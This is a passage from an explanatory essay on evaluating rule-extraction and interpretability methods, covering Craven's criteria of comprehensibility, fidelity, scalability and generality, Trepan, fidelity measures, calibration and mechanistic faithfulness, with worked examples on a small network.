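# Evaluating rule-extraction and interpretability methods on comprehensibility, fidelity, scalability and generality

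## Rule extraction and the four criteria

Rule extraction turns a trained machine-learning model that people cannot read into a readable description, usually a set of if-then rules or a decision tree. The model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the units after it. Researchers have published rule-extraction methods since the late 1980s. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) proposed four criteria for judging these methods: comprehensibility, fidelity, scalability and generality.

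The target model is the trained model that someone wants explained. An extraction method takes a target model and returns an extracted description of it, in any form.

### Why describe a network in rules

Anyone with a trained network can inspect all its weights, but the weights are hard to interpret. Craven gives several reasons. The networks of his day already had hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one input often depends on the values of the others, so a single weight means little by itself. Concepts also tend to be spread across many hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs, and each unit tends to play a part in many concepts.

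For many problems, it is probably sensible to train a readable model from the start. On some problems, though, networks predict better than decision trees, and the user must choose between accuracy and readability. Rule extraction is an attempt to avoid that choice.

Craven lists five uses for a readable description of a model. People can check how the model reaches its decisions before they trust it, for instance in medical diagnosis. They may also notice new relationships in the data, explain a single decision, find better input features for the next model, or, if training started from expert rules, see how it changed them. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, gives a similar list and adds that an experienced reader of the rules may be able to predict where a network will fail because its training data were sparse. He is cautious about software verification.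 Extracted rules do not prove that a network meets its specification, but an engineer can compare them with it, which he considers about half-way to verification.

These uses place different requirements on a description. Someone vetting a diagnostic network for a hospital needs rules that reproduce the network's behavior, including its mistakes, because tidier rules would hide the faults the check is meant to find. A looser match is acceptable when searching for new relationships in the data, provided the rules are true of the data.

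### The task and Craven's four definitions

Craven defines rule extraction as producing, from a trained network and its training data, a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior".

A description is correct here if it matches the network, even when the network is wrong. If a network classifies a healthy patient as ill, a good description of that network does the same. So accuracy and output fidelity are separate measures. Accuracy is how often a model or a description gives the correct answer about the world. Output fidelity is how often, or how closely, a description's outputs match those of the target model. The definition leaves out how the network arrives at its outputs. Internal faithfulness is how well a description matches that process, and a description with perfect output fidelity may have very little of it.

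In Craven's list, comprehensibility means that a method should produce descriptions that domain experts can understand. When he repeats the list before his experiments, he writes "humanly comprehensible" and does not mention experts. These are different standards, because a cardiologist can follow rules about electrocardiograms that most other people could not.

Fidelity means that the description should accurately model the network it came from.

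Scalability means that the method should cope with networks that have large input spaces and many units and weighted connections. Craven separates how the running time grows with the number of inputs, units and weights from how the description grows. A method may do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an algorithm may finish quickly but produce ten thousand rules, which is too many to help a reader.

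Generality means that a method should need no special training regime and should work on any network architecture, with any arrangement of units and any activation function (the fixed function that turns a unit's summed input into its output). Craven later extends the idea to other models that are hard to read, such as ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models.

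Comprehensibility and fidelity are properties of a description, so one can assess them by examining a single extracted tree. One tree is not enough to assess scalability and generality, which are properties of the method.

### Decision trees and m-of-n tests

A decision tree classifies a case by a series of tests, each at an internal node of the tree. Craven illustrates this with a made-up tree for heart disease. The test at the root is whether the patient's resting electrocardiogram is normal, is abnormal or shows hypertrophy, and each result leads down a different branch. Further down, one test compares the cholesterol level with 200 and another checks the patient's sex. Every path ends in a leaf labelled "disease" or "okay". Any case must end up at some leaf, so a tree covers every possible case, whereas a list of rules may leave some cases with no rule that applies.

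The simplest rules are conjunctive, meaning that they give a yes when all their conditions hold. They get long quickly when the evidence is cumulative, as it often is in medicine, where a diagnosis may depend on having enough symptoms out of a list. An m-of-n test covers this situation because it holds when at least m of its n conditions hold. Craven's example is 2-of-{x1, not x2, x3}, which means the same as "x1 and not x2, or x1 and x3, or not x2 and x3".

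The saving grows with n. A 5-of-10 test takes one line, but writing it as conjunctive rules takes 252, one for each way of choosing five conditions from ten. That one line may be harder to understand than its length suggests, so Craven counts feature references instead of counting each test as a single item. A feature reference is one mention of an input feature, and an m-of-n test contains n of them.

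### A network small enough to check by hand

One of Craven's figures shows a network with five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, and a single output unit. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. The weights on x1 and x2 are 7.1 each, and those on x3, x4 and x5 are 2.5 each. The output is "yes" when the weighted sum exceeds 4.5.

Craven gives two rules for it. The output is "yes" if 1-of-{x1, x2} holds, and it is "yes" if 2-of-{x3, x4, x5} holds; otherwise it is "no". Five yes/no inputs have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which fall into five groups:

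| x1 and x2 | How many of x3, x4, x5 are "yes" | Weighted sum | Network's output | Does either rule hold? | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both "no" | 0 | 0 | no | no | 1 |
| both "no" | 1 | 2.5 | no | no | 3 |
| both "no" | 2 | 5.0 | yes | yes | 3 |
| both "no" | 3 | 7.5 | yes | yes | 1 |
| at least one "yes" | any number | 7.1 or more | yes | yes | 24 |

The rules agree with the network on all 32 combinations (28 "yes" and 4 "no"), so their output fidelity is perfect. They refer to features five times. In conjunctive form, the same function requires five rules: x1; x2; x3 and x4; x3 and x5; x4 and x5.

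The rules don't show that x1 has nearly three times the weight of x3, or that the sum exceeds the threshold by 0.5 in one case and by 17.2 in another. This information isn't needed to determine the yes/no output.

### Reading the weights or querying the model

Such rules can be extracted in two broad ways. A weight-based method, which the older literature calls decompositional, uses the target model's weights or internal activations. Craven's small network comes from his account of one such method, the MofN algorithm of Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik. The algorithm groups each unit's incoming weights by size and replaces every weight with the average of its group. It then drops the groups that cannot affect the result, readjusts the thresholds and forms a rule from what remains. In this network, the groups are two weights of 7.1 and three of 2.5.

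In a network with hidden units, the algorithm writes rules for each unit separately and then combines them. For example, the output might be "yes" when hidden unit h1 or h2 is on. If h1 is on when x1 and x2 hold, and h2 is on when x5 holds, then the output is "yes" when x1 and x2 both hold or when x5 holds. This only works if each hidden unit is more or less fully on or fully off, and Craven points out that hidden units in trained networks often take values in between.

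A query-based, or pedagogical, method uses only the target model's answers to chosen inputs. For the small network, one could run all 32 combinations, write down the outputs and look for rules that fit them. With fifty yes/no inputs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so a practical method has to choose its queries. Diederich describes a simple version for support vector machines, another family of models that are hard to read. The machine is trained on one part of the data, its answers on another part are recorded, and an ordinary decision-tree learner is trained on those answers. Because query-based methods ignore the weights, they cannot distinguish between two models that give identical outputs but work differently inside. There are also mixed methods, which Andrews, Diederich and Tickle called eclectic.

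Craven sorts methods slightly differently, into "local" methods, which extract rules for each unit, and "global" methods, which relate inputs directly to outputs. A global method need not be query-based. Stephen Gallant's method, for example, produces rules from inputs to outputs, but it needs the network's weights because it tests each candidate rule by passing ranges of activation through the network.

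Later work on large networks extracts other kinds of description, such as circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. It is part of the model itself, whereas a rule set is a replacement for the model, written in another language.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's internal activations using a few active features from a large set. People or other models then label the features. The labelled features describe what the model represents at some point inside it, which may or may not determine its output.

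### Trepan

Craven tried to meet his four criteria with Trepan, an algorithm he published with Shavlik, his thesis adviser. Trepan treats extraction as a learning problem whose target is the network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes the network as a black box that answers queries.

Trepan first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs, then grows a decision tree from the root. In an ordinary tree learner, each test divides the examples among the branches, so the tests near the bottom are chosen from only a few examples. When too few training examples reach a node, Trepan generates artificial ones that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node and uses the network to label them. The minimum was 1,000 examples per node in the paper and 10,000 in the main experiments of the thesis. Trepan draws the artificial examples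 from a model of the training data so that the tree matches the network most closely where real cases are likely to fall.

Trepan chooses a test for a node by starting with the single-feature test that best separates the network's "yes" cases from its "no" cases. It then tries to improve that test by adding conditions one at a time to form an m-of-n test. The thesis version scores tests by information gain, which is how much knowing a test's result reduces the average uncertainty about the network's output, measured in bits.

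In the small network, for example, if all 32 combinations are equally likely, a test on x1 alone gains 0.138 bits and a test on x3 alone gains 0.027, so the search starts from x1 (or x2, which ties with it). Adding x2 to make 1-of-{x1, x2} raises the gain to 0.294, and no third feature raises it further, so that test goes at the root.

The next decision is which node to expand. Most tree learners finish one branch before they start another. Trepan takes the best node first, where the score of a node N is

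f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)).

Here reach(N) is the estimated fraction of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity(N) is the fraction of those on which the current tree agrees with the network. The product reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)) is the share of all cases that the tree gets wrong at that node, and so the most that expanding the node could correct. In the small network, three quarters of the combinations pass the root test, and the network outputs "yes" for all of them, so that node scores 0.75 × 0 = 0. The remaining quarter splits evenly between "yes" and "no", so any single label is wrong half the time and the node scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Trepan therefore expands that node. Every example it generates there must have x1 and x2 both set to "no", and the same kind of search leads from x3 to 2-of-{x3, x4, x5}, which separates the cases perfectly. The finished tree has two internal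 nodes and agrees with the network on every input.

Real networks can seldom be described this exactly in a few rules. Craven conjectured that in many domains no concise description matches the target model perfectly, and designed Trepan so that the user limits the number of internal nodes in the tree. Trepan expands the best node first, so a tree stopped early still contains the most useful tests. In Craven's experiments, on networks far larger than this one, the trees agreed with their networks on most test cases but not all.

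### The scheme of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle

A year before Craven's thesis, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the field and set out their own scheme in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. Diederich gives its five headings as translucency, rule quality, expressive power, portability and algorithmic complexity. Rule quality has four parts: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Duch's version of the scheme, in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, includes "specialized network training schemes" and the treatment of linguistic variables but leaves out portability. This difference matters less than it seems to, because a method's portability depends largely on whether it needs a specially trained network.

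| Scheme of Andrews and colleagues | Craven's criteria |
|---|---|
| Quality: comprehensibility | Comprehensibility |
| Quality: fidelity | Fidelity |
| Quality: accuracy | No partner |
| Quality: consistency | No partner |
| Algorithmic complexity | Scalability, as regards running time |
| No separate heading | Scalability, as regards the length of the description |
| Portability | Generality |
| Expressive power | No partner |
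| Translucency | No partner |

Even the criteria the two schemes share differ in detail. The 1995 scheme defines comprehensibility as size, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. Craven defines it by whether people understand the description, but measures it by size because understanding is hard to measure. The 1995 scheme demands more on fidelity. In Diederich's account, a faithful rule set mimics the network's behaviour "by capturing all of the information represented in the ANN" (artificial neural network). Read strictly, this requires more than matching outputs, and the two rules for the small network would fail because they discard the relative size of the weights.

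Some of the gaps come from a difference in purpose. Craven wrote a list of goals for a new algorithm, so a method can do well or badly on each of his criteria. The 1995 scheme is a taxonomy, which *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) describes as a basis for systematic comparison and extends to further types of network. Translucency classifies methods by how far they look inside the network, without ranking them, with weight-based methods at one end and query-based methods at the other. Expressive power likewise classifies methods by the kind of rule they can produce. Craven treats it as a design choice when he gives Trepan m-of-n tests.

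Accuracy is missing from his four criteria for a better reason. It depends on the target model as well as on the extraction, so even a perfect description of a poor network will predict poorly. He still measures accuracy alongside the four.

Unlike the other criteria, consistency concerns more than one training run. A rule set is consistent, in Diederich's wording, if the network yields rule sets that classify unseen examples the same way "under differing training sessions". Suppose someone retrains the small network and the three lower weights come out at 2.2 instead of 2.5. Two of them now add up to 4.4, which is below 4.5, so the correct second rule becomes 3-of-{x3, x4, x5}. Each rule set matches its own network on every input, yet the two disagree on 3 of the 32 input combinations, so the inconsistency comes entirely from the training. A low consistency score may therefore reflect an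 unstable extraction method or an unstable network, and the score alone does not distinguish them. It is still useful to anyone who wants to read the rules as knowledge about the world, because a rule that disappears when the network is retrained probably did not describe a real pattern in the data.

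## Fidelity as agreement between outputs

Output fidelity depends on the choice of inputs. Let f be the target model, g the extracted description and D a distribution of inputs, which specifies how often each input occurs. The output fidelity of g is the probability that g and f give the same output for an input x from D:

fidelity(g) = P(g(x) = f(x)), where x comes from D.

If g and f agree on every possible input, the fidelity is 100% whatever D is. The two rules for the small network in the previous section achieve this, as do some descriptions of larger models. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that turns an ensemble of decision trees into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. Usually, though, checking every input is infeasible. Vidal and Schiffer also proved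 that deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in all cases. Researchers therefore generally estimate fidelity from a sample.

Craven ran each tree and its network on a test set and recorded the percentage of examples on which they agreed. He gives two reasons for using examples that Trepan had not used to build the trees. First, Trepan chose the tests in each tree to fit the examples it had, so agreement on those would be biased upward. Second, test examples come from the same source as real cases, so each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

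Fidelity measured on made-up inputs is an estimate for the made-up distribution, however precise it is. Such inputs are easy to use in large numbers, because measuring fidelity requires only the target model's answers, whereas measuring accuracy requires correct ones. Craven's experiments suggest how much the choice of distribution can matter. When he had Trepan generate its queries uniformly over all possible inputs, the trees matched their networks considerably less well on real test examples in three of his six classification problems. In one of those, the diagnosis of faults in telephone lines, even Trepan's usual generator missed dependencies among the features, and trees grown from the training examples alone had higher fidelity.

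A fidelity estimate from a sample also has sampling error. If the agreement rate is F on n independent test examples, the standard error is √(F(1 − F)/n), and the true fidelity usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. At 90% agreement, this margin is 6 percentage points with 100 examples and about 2 with 1,000.

Researchers still measure fidelity as agreement on held-out data. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, approximates a boosted ensemble with a decision tree and reports a fidelity of 0.921. It adds that a deeper tree would agree with the ensemble more often but give more complex rules.

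### Two descriptions of the small network

The small network outputs "yes" if x1 or x2 is "yes", or if at least two of x3, x4 and x5 are. Suppose there are two shorter descriptions of it. One is "x1 or x2", and the other is that the output is "yes" for every input.

If all 32 combinations are equally likely, both descriptions agree with the network on 28 of them, or 87.5%. "x1 or x2" fails on the four combinations where x1 and x2 are both "no" but at least two of the other inputs are "yes". The constant answer fails on the four where the network outputs "no". The two descriptions have the same fidelity even though "x1 or x2" captures most of the network's behavior and the constant answer captures only its most common output.

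Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were independent but each kept its own overall rate of "yes". "x1 or x2" gives "yes" on 24 of the 32 combinations and the network does so on 28, so pₑ = 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.6875. Therefore κ = (0.875 − 0.6875) / (1 − 0.6875) = 0.6. For the constant answer, the expected and observed agreement are both 0.875, so κ = 0.

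Changing the distribution of inputs changes the scores even though the network and both descriptions stay the same:

| How often each input is "yes" | "x1 or x2": agreement | "x1 or x2": κ | Always "yes": agreement | Always "yes": κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five half the time | 87.5% | 0.60 | 87.5% | 0 |
| x1 and x2 half the time, the others a tenth | 99.3% | 0.98 | 75.7% | 0 |
| x1 and x2 a tenth of the time, the others half | 59.5% | 0.28 | 59.5% | 0 |

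The inputs vary independently of each other. In the second row, "x1 or x2" is wrong only when x1 and x2 are both "no" (probability 0.25) and at least two of the other three inputs are "yes" (probability 0.028). The product is 0.007, so the fidelity is 99.3%. In the third row, the same description is wrong in two cases out of five. We therefore learn little about a description from its fidelity unless we also know the distribution of the inputs.

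Kappa also depends on the distribution, and it doesn't show which outputs the description gets wrong. Counting the matches separately for each output does show this. Over the 32 combinations, "x1 or x2" matches all 4 of the network's "no" outputs and 24 of its 28 "yes" outputs, while always answering "yes" matches none of the 4 and all of the 28. Craven's fidelity figures are raw agreement, so it helps to know how often the network gives its most common answer. A description that always gave that answer would agree with the network exactly that often.

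Some methods deliberately use a very narrow distribution of inputs. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the target model's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity on data generated around that input. In the small network, "x1 or x2" agrees with the network on the input with five "no"s and on the five inputs that differ from it in one place. Its local fidelity is therefore 100%, but this score does not reflect the four combinations further away where the rule fails.

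### When disagreements matter little

A fidelity percentage counts every disagreement equally, even with a sensible distribution of inputs. Two of Craven's experiments suggest that this can make a tree look worse than it is.

In the first, the target model was a network that Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained to predict daily changes in the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. The network's output was a number, but Craven used Trepan to model only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall. A tree with one internal node agreed with the network on about 80% of the test days. Adding nodes, up to 31, hardly changed this figure, and Craven calls the result disappointing.

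He then simulated trading on the predictions. Over the test period, the profit from following the extracted tree rose and fell closely with the profit from following the network. Trees that ordinary learners built directly from the data did not track the network's profit nearly as well, and the best of them earned about ten percentage points less. Craven's explanation is that the network's predictions cluster around zero, so a tiny difference often turns a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The tree misses some of these small sign changes but captures the large predicted moves.

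The test period was only 216 days. At 80% agreement, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the true fidelity could plausibly be from 75% to 85%. This assumes the days are independent, and the uncertainty is larger if disagreements cluster on consecutive days.

The accuracy figures offer a partial check on Craven's explanation. There are only two possible answers, so on each day that the network and the tree disagree, exactly one of them is right. The network was right on 61.6% of the days (133) and the tree on 60.6% (131), so each was right on about half of the roughly 43 days when they disagreed. That fits Craven's account, because predictions close to zero should be little better than guesses. However, gains and losses on those days may also have offset each other, so the similar profits are weaker evidence that the tree matches the network than they appear.

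The second experiment gives a more direct look at the disagreements. Crites and Barto had trained a network to control elevator cars in a simulated ten-story building with four cars. At each decision, the network estimates the long-run value of stopping and of continuing, where shorter waits for passengers count as better, and the car takes the action with the higher value. Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with downward traffic only, and Trepan used the resulting 16,623 decisions to build a tree with four internal nodes. He then measured its fidelity on fresh runs:

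| Traffic | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down, with twice as much up traffic | 91.9% |

Fidelity rose slightly under traffic patterns that were absent from the extraction data, perhaps because those patterns contain more clear-cut decisions.

Craven plotted the two estimated values for a random sample of decisions under downward traffic. The disagreements lay close to the line where stopping and continuing have equal value. Where the network gave one action a clearly higher value, the tree almost always chose that action too. He suggests that in such problems the tree could answer "either" for near-ties. Another option would be to report the average value lost through disagreements alongside the percentage.

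All the test decisions behind these figures came from runs in which the network controlled the car. If the tree took over, a different choice at one floor would lead to situations the network might never have reached, and the tree's fidelity there could be lower. This matters to anyone who plans to replace the network with the tree, but not to someone who only wants to understand the network.

Part of the problem in both cases comes from turning numbers into classes. Comparing the numbers directly avoids this. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which condenses many local explanations into a few, defines fidelity as an average loss. The loss is squared error for numerical outputs and squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two sets of probabilities, for class probabilities. If the target model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and the description gives it 0.49, the classes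 fully disagree, but the squared Hellinger distance is only 0.0002. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the classes also disagree, but the distance is 0.56. Lower values mean better fidelity under this definition, so the figure is easy to misread.

Another common choice for numerical outputs is R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between g and f) / (variance of f).

R² is 1 for a description that matches f exactly and 0 for one that always gives f's average output, so it corrects for constant answers much as kappa does.

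### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

None of these measures uses the correct answer. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argues that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. One of his own algorithms had produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and the reverse in another.

In his argument, Zhou adds one example to the test set, chosen so that the network gets it wrong. The rules then lose accuracy if they give the network's answer, or fidelity if they give the correct one. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and concludes that in many cases rules cannot have both high fidelity and high accuracy.

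He is right about that one example, but the general conclusion needs more. Take a problem with two classes, and let A be the network's accuracy. Let w be the share of all cases where the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it, and r the share where the network is right and the rules disagree with it. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong answer gives the right one, so the rules correct the network on a share w and add new errors on a share r:

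fidelity = 1 − w − r

accuracy of the rules = A + w − r

The rules' fidelity and accuracy sum to 1 + A − 2r. As long as r is above zero, better rules could improve both. A gain in one requires an equal loss in the other only when r is zero, meaning the rules make no errors of their own.

In the exchange-rate experiment, fidelity was about 0.80, accuracy was 0.606 and A was 0.616, which gives an r of about 0.105 and a w of about 0.095. More than half of the tree's disagreements with the network were new errors, so the tree was far from the point where the dilemma applies.

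An extraction method usually cannot distinguish the two kinds of disagreement, because it uses only the network's answers. Matching the network more closely tends to remove some of both, so the rules' accuracy moves towards the network's. Zhou writes that accuracy must fall to the network's level as fidelity approaches 100%, which is true if the rules started out more accurate than the network, as he says several researchers had observed. In all six of Craven's classification problems, the extracted trees were less accurate than the networks, so perfect fidelity would have raised the trees' accuracy.

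Zhou proposes separating two goals. Rule extraction "using" neural networks aims to produce an accurate and readable model, and the network is only a tool for getting one, so he would drop fidelity from the evaluation. Rule extraction "for" neural networks aims to understand the network, so he would drop accuracy instead. In that case, rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable because they misrepresent what it does.

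Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, pursue the first goal. For each data set, they built many pairs of readable models, extracting one from an opaque, high-accuracy model and learning the other directly from the data. They counted a data set as suitable for rule extraction if the extracted model was more accurate in most pairs, regardless of how closely its rules matched the opaque model.

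The separation seems right for choosing between methods, but the dropped measure is still worth recording. If extracted rules predict badly, their fidelity helps show whether the network or the extraction is at fault, and the two faults need different repairs.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tests whether high fidelity implies good predictions. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model's fidelity, measured as R², was 0.92. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and this linear model only 0.67, below the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the data.

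The linear description scores 0.67 against the network's 0.87 because it leaves out the nonlinear part that gave the network its advantage. It is harder to explain why it also scores below the directly trained linear model's 0.78. If both linear models were the best fits on the data used to score them, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would require about 85% of the network's squared error (0.11 out of 0.13) to be a linear function of the inputs. A well-trained network should have little linear error left, so a linear description of it should predict about as well as the directly trained model. This part of the result probably reflects something particular to that network or the way the models were fitted. The result still illustrates that a description can capture 92% of the variation in a model's outputs and miss the part that makes the model useful.

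### A fidelity estimate for each leaf

A single fidelity figure also averages over parts of the description whose fidelity may differ greatly. Over the 32 combinations, the network always agrees with "x1 or x2" when the rule gives "yes", but only half the time when it gives "no". The overall 87.5% averages three quarters of the combinations at 100% and one quarter at 50%, and the two separate figures would be much more useful to a reader.

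A decision tree's training examples give an estimate of each leaf's fidelity. If the network answers "yes" for 19 of the 20 examples in a leaf, the estimate is 95%. Such estimates are usually too high, because the learner chose its tests to make the leaves as uniform as possible on those same examples. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) corrects them with a technique called Venn-Abers prediction, which works as follows for a network with two possible answers.

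1. They train the network on two thirds of the training data and extract a tree from it. The remaining third is a calibration set.
2. They run the calibration examples through both models. Each example gets a score from the tree, which is the proportion of "yes" in its leaf, and an answer from the network.
3. To assess a new case, they add it to the calibration set with the answer "no" and fit a step function that estimates the frequency of "yes" from the score and never decreases as the score rises. Its value for the new case is p₀.
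4. They repeat the fit with the answer "yes" to get p₁. The interval from p₀ to p₁ is the estimated probability that the network answers "yes".

If a leaf has n calibration examples, k of them with the answer "yes", and the fit does not pool it with other leaves, the interval runs from k/(n + 1) to (k + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if 18 of 19 examples have the answer "yes", the interval is 0.90 to 0.95. The more calibration examples a leaf has, the narrower its interval.

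Johansson and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with 91,456 parameters that predicts whether a molecule will inhibit a certain liver enzyme, which can interfere with other drugs. The shortest rule they list predicts "no inhibition" if a molecule's partition coefficient, a measure related to how well it dissolves in water, is at most 1.2. The fidelity interval for this rule is 0.961 to 1.0. Another leaf of the tree has an interval of 0.451 to 0.656, and they label it "indecisive". A chemist could check the first rule against what is known about such molecules, and would learn from the second leaf that the tree does not describe the network simply in that region.

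They also tested the method on 25 public data sets. Without calibration, the trees overestimated their own fidelity by 6 percentage points on average, and by 19 points on the worst data set, where the actual fidelity was about 72%. With calibration, the average difference was under one point. The expected calibration error, which groups cases by estimated fidelity and averages the gaps between estimated and actual fidelity, fell from 0.064 to 0.018 and improved on 22 of the 25 data sets. Calibration left only two thirds of the data for training, which slightly reduced the networks' average accuracy, from 80.6% to 79.9%.

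The guarantee behind Venn-Abers prediction concerns averages over many cases, so Johansson and colleagues overstate it when they write that a user "would always know exactly how well" the tree approximates the model for every instance. The interval is not a margin of error for one leaf. For a leaf with 18 agreements out of 19, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to nearly 1, far wider than the Venn-Abers interval of 0.90 to 0.95. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

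### Away from the training distribution

That assumption fails whenever the inputs change. In the second row of the table for the small network, when "x1 or x2" gives the answer "no", the network does too 97.2% of the time. A calibrated estimate would be close to this figure. If x3, x4 and x5 become as common as they are in the third row, the true figure drops to 50%, although neither the network nor the description has changed.

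Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the same kind of failure in small transformer language models. They trained the models to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the part of each model that determines which earlier bracket it attends to, for instance by compressing its internal representations to a few dimensions. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified and original models made nearly identical predictions on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions.

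The errors went in both directions. A different simplification, which made the model attend to exactly one earlier bracket, did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated the original model. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models, which they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. These gaps were larger for predictions that require an exact rule, such as matching brackets, than for those where many nearby clues help.

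In another experiment, Eshbaugh used housing data for the middle 80% of incomes to train a network and fit a linear description of it. Fidelity was about 0.65 for both this group and the top tenth, but only 0.289 for the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network being highly nonlinear at low incomes. R² also divides by the variance of the network's outputs, so a group with more uniform outputs can score lower even if the description's errors are no larger. The linear description predicted house prices worse than the network in the middle group but better than it in the top group, although fidelity was nearly the same. Stable fidelity under a change of inputs therefore does not show that the target model is still performing well.

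*ShapShift* (2026) explains why a model's average prediction differs between two groups of cases, and for models other than trees it does so through an extracted tree. In one example, a neural network's average prediction rises by 0.083 from one group to the other. For yes/no outputs, a tree that disagrees with the network on 5% of cases in each group could misstate such a change by up to 0.10, which is more than the change itself. *ShapShift* therefore grows the tree with a criterion that targets the change between the groups. This explained more of the change than ordinary tree growing at every tree size, with a moderate advantage on one data set and a very large one on another.

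Explanation methods can also create unfamiliar inputs. Some methods for graph networks, which process data such as molecules as sets of connected points, assign weights to the connections, although the network was trained only on unweighted graphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) builds a substitute model that can handle weighted graphs, then compares it with the original on unweighted ones. The comparison covers individual predictions as well as accuracy, which is sensible because two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on as few as 80% of cases. But high agreement on unweighted graphs does not establish what the substitute should predict for weighted ones, where the original model's outputs are presumably an unreliable guide.

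Measuring fidelity on unfamiliar inputs, unlike measuring accuracy, doesn't require correct answers, which may not exist yet. The target model will produce an output for any input in the right format, so anyone who can specify the unfamiliar inputs can measure fidelity on them before they occur. Thinking of the right inputs is hard, particularly because a description can match the model's usual outputs through a different computation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the proxy fidelity problem.

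## Fidelity to the model's internal computation

Suppose someone builds a second version of the small network. The original, network A, adds up all five weighted inputs and compares the total with 4.5. Network B has two hidden units. One turns on when x1 + x2 is above 0.5, the other when x3 + x4 + x5 is above 1.5, and the output is "yes" if either is on. A and B give the same answer on all 32 input combinations, so any description has the same output fidelity to both.

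Craven's two rules match both networks perfectly, but they describe only B's computation. B has one hidden unit for "1-of-{x1, x2}" and another for "2-of-{x3, x4, x5}", whereas A puts all five inputs into one sum and never computes either condition separately. Disabling B's second hidden unit reduces B to "x1 or x2", but A has no corresponding unit to disable. The networks also differ on inputs between "yes" and "no". If a faulty sensor reports 0.4 for x1 while x3 is "yes" and the rest are "no", A's sum is 0.4 × 7.1 + 2.5 = 5.34 and A outputs "yes". B outputs "no" because neither of its hidden units turns on.

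Some different mechanisms produce the same output for every possible input, so tests of outputs alone cannot distinguish them. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list but use different steps.

### Does an explanation have to match the mechanism?

The thought experiment supports an argument with four premises:

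1. An explanation of a model is a claim about how the model reaches its outputs.
2. Two models can give the same outputs on every input and reach them in different ways.
3. Output fidelity depends only on outputs, so a description has the same output fidelity to both models.
4. A claim about how one of the models works can be false of the other.

Even perfect output fidelity therefore cannot establish that an explanation is true without evidence about the mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this reasoning to readable substitutes for language models, and compares such a substitute to a model organism in biology. Findings about the substitute hold for the original only if the two are alike in the relevant respects.

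The usual reply is to reject the first premise, at least for some purposes. Someone who wants to predict a model on familiar inputs needs a description that agrees with it on those inputs, and output fidelity measures that agreement. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* goes a little further, caring about a wrong mechanism only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A defender of the post replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on unfamiliar inputs too, so matching the mechanism is a stronger requirement than predicting well.

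On the reader's view, the mechanism still matters indirectly. Nobody can test every unfamiliar input, and a description that matches the mechanism gives some reason to expect agreement on untested inputs. The mechanism matters directly when the question is about the mechanism itself, as in the post's example of whether a model solves a math problem by working through the intermediate steps or by recalling the answer. It also matters to anyone who plans to edit the model, as with B's hidden unit. The reply seems right that output fidelity is enough for predicting familiar cases.

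### How a removal test works

Researchers usually don't know the true mechanism, so they can't compare a proposed circuit with it. Instead, they disable everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behavior remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

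The task was to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, so the right name is "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The test had four steps:

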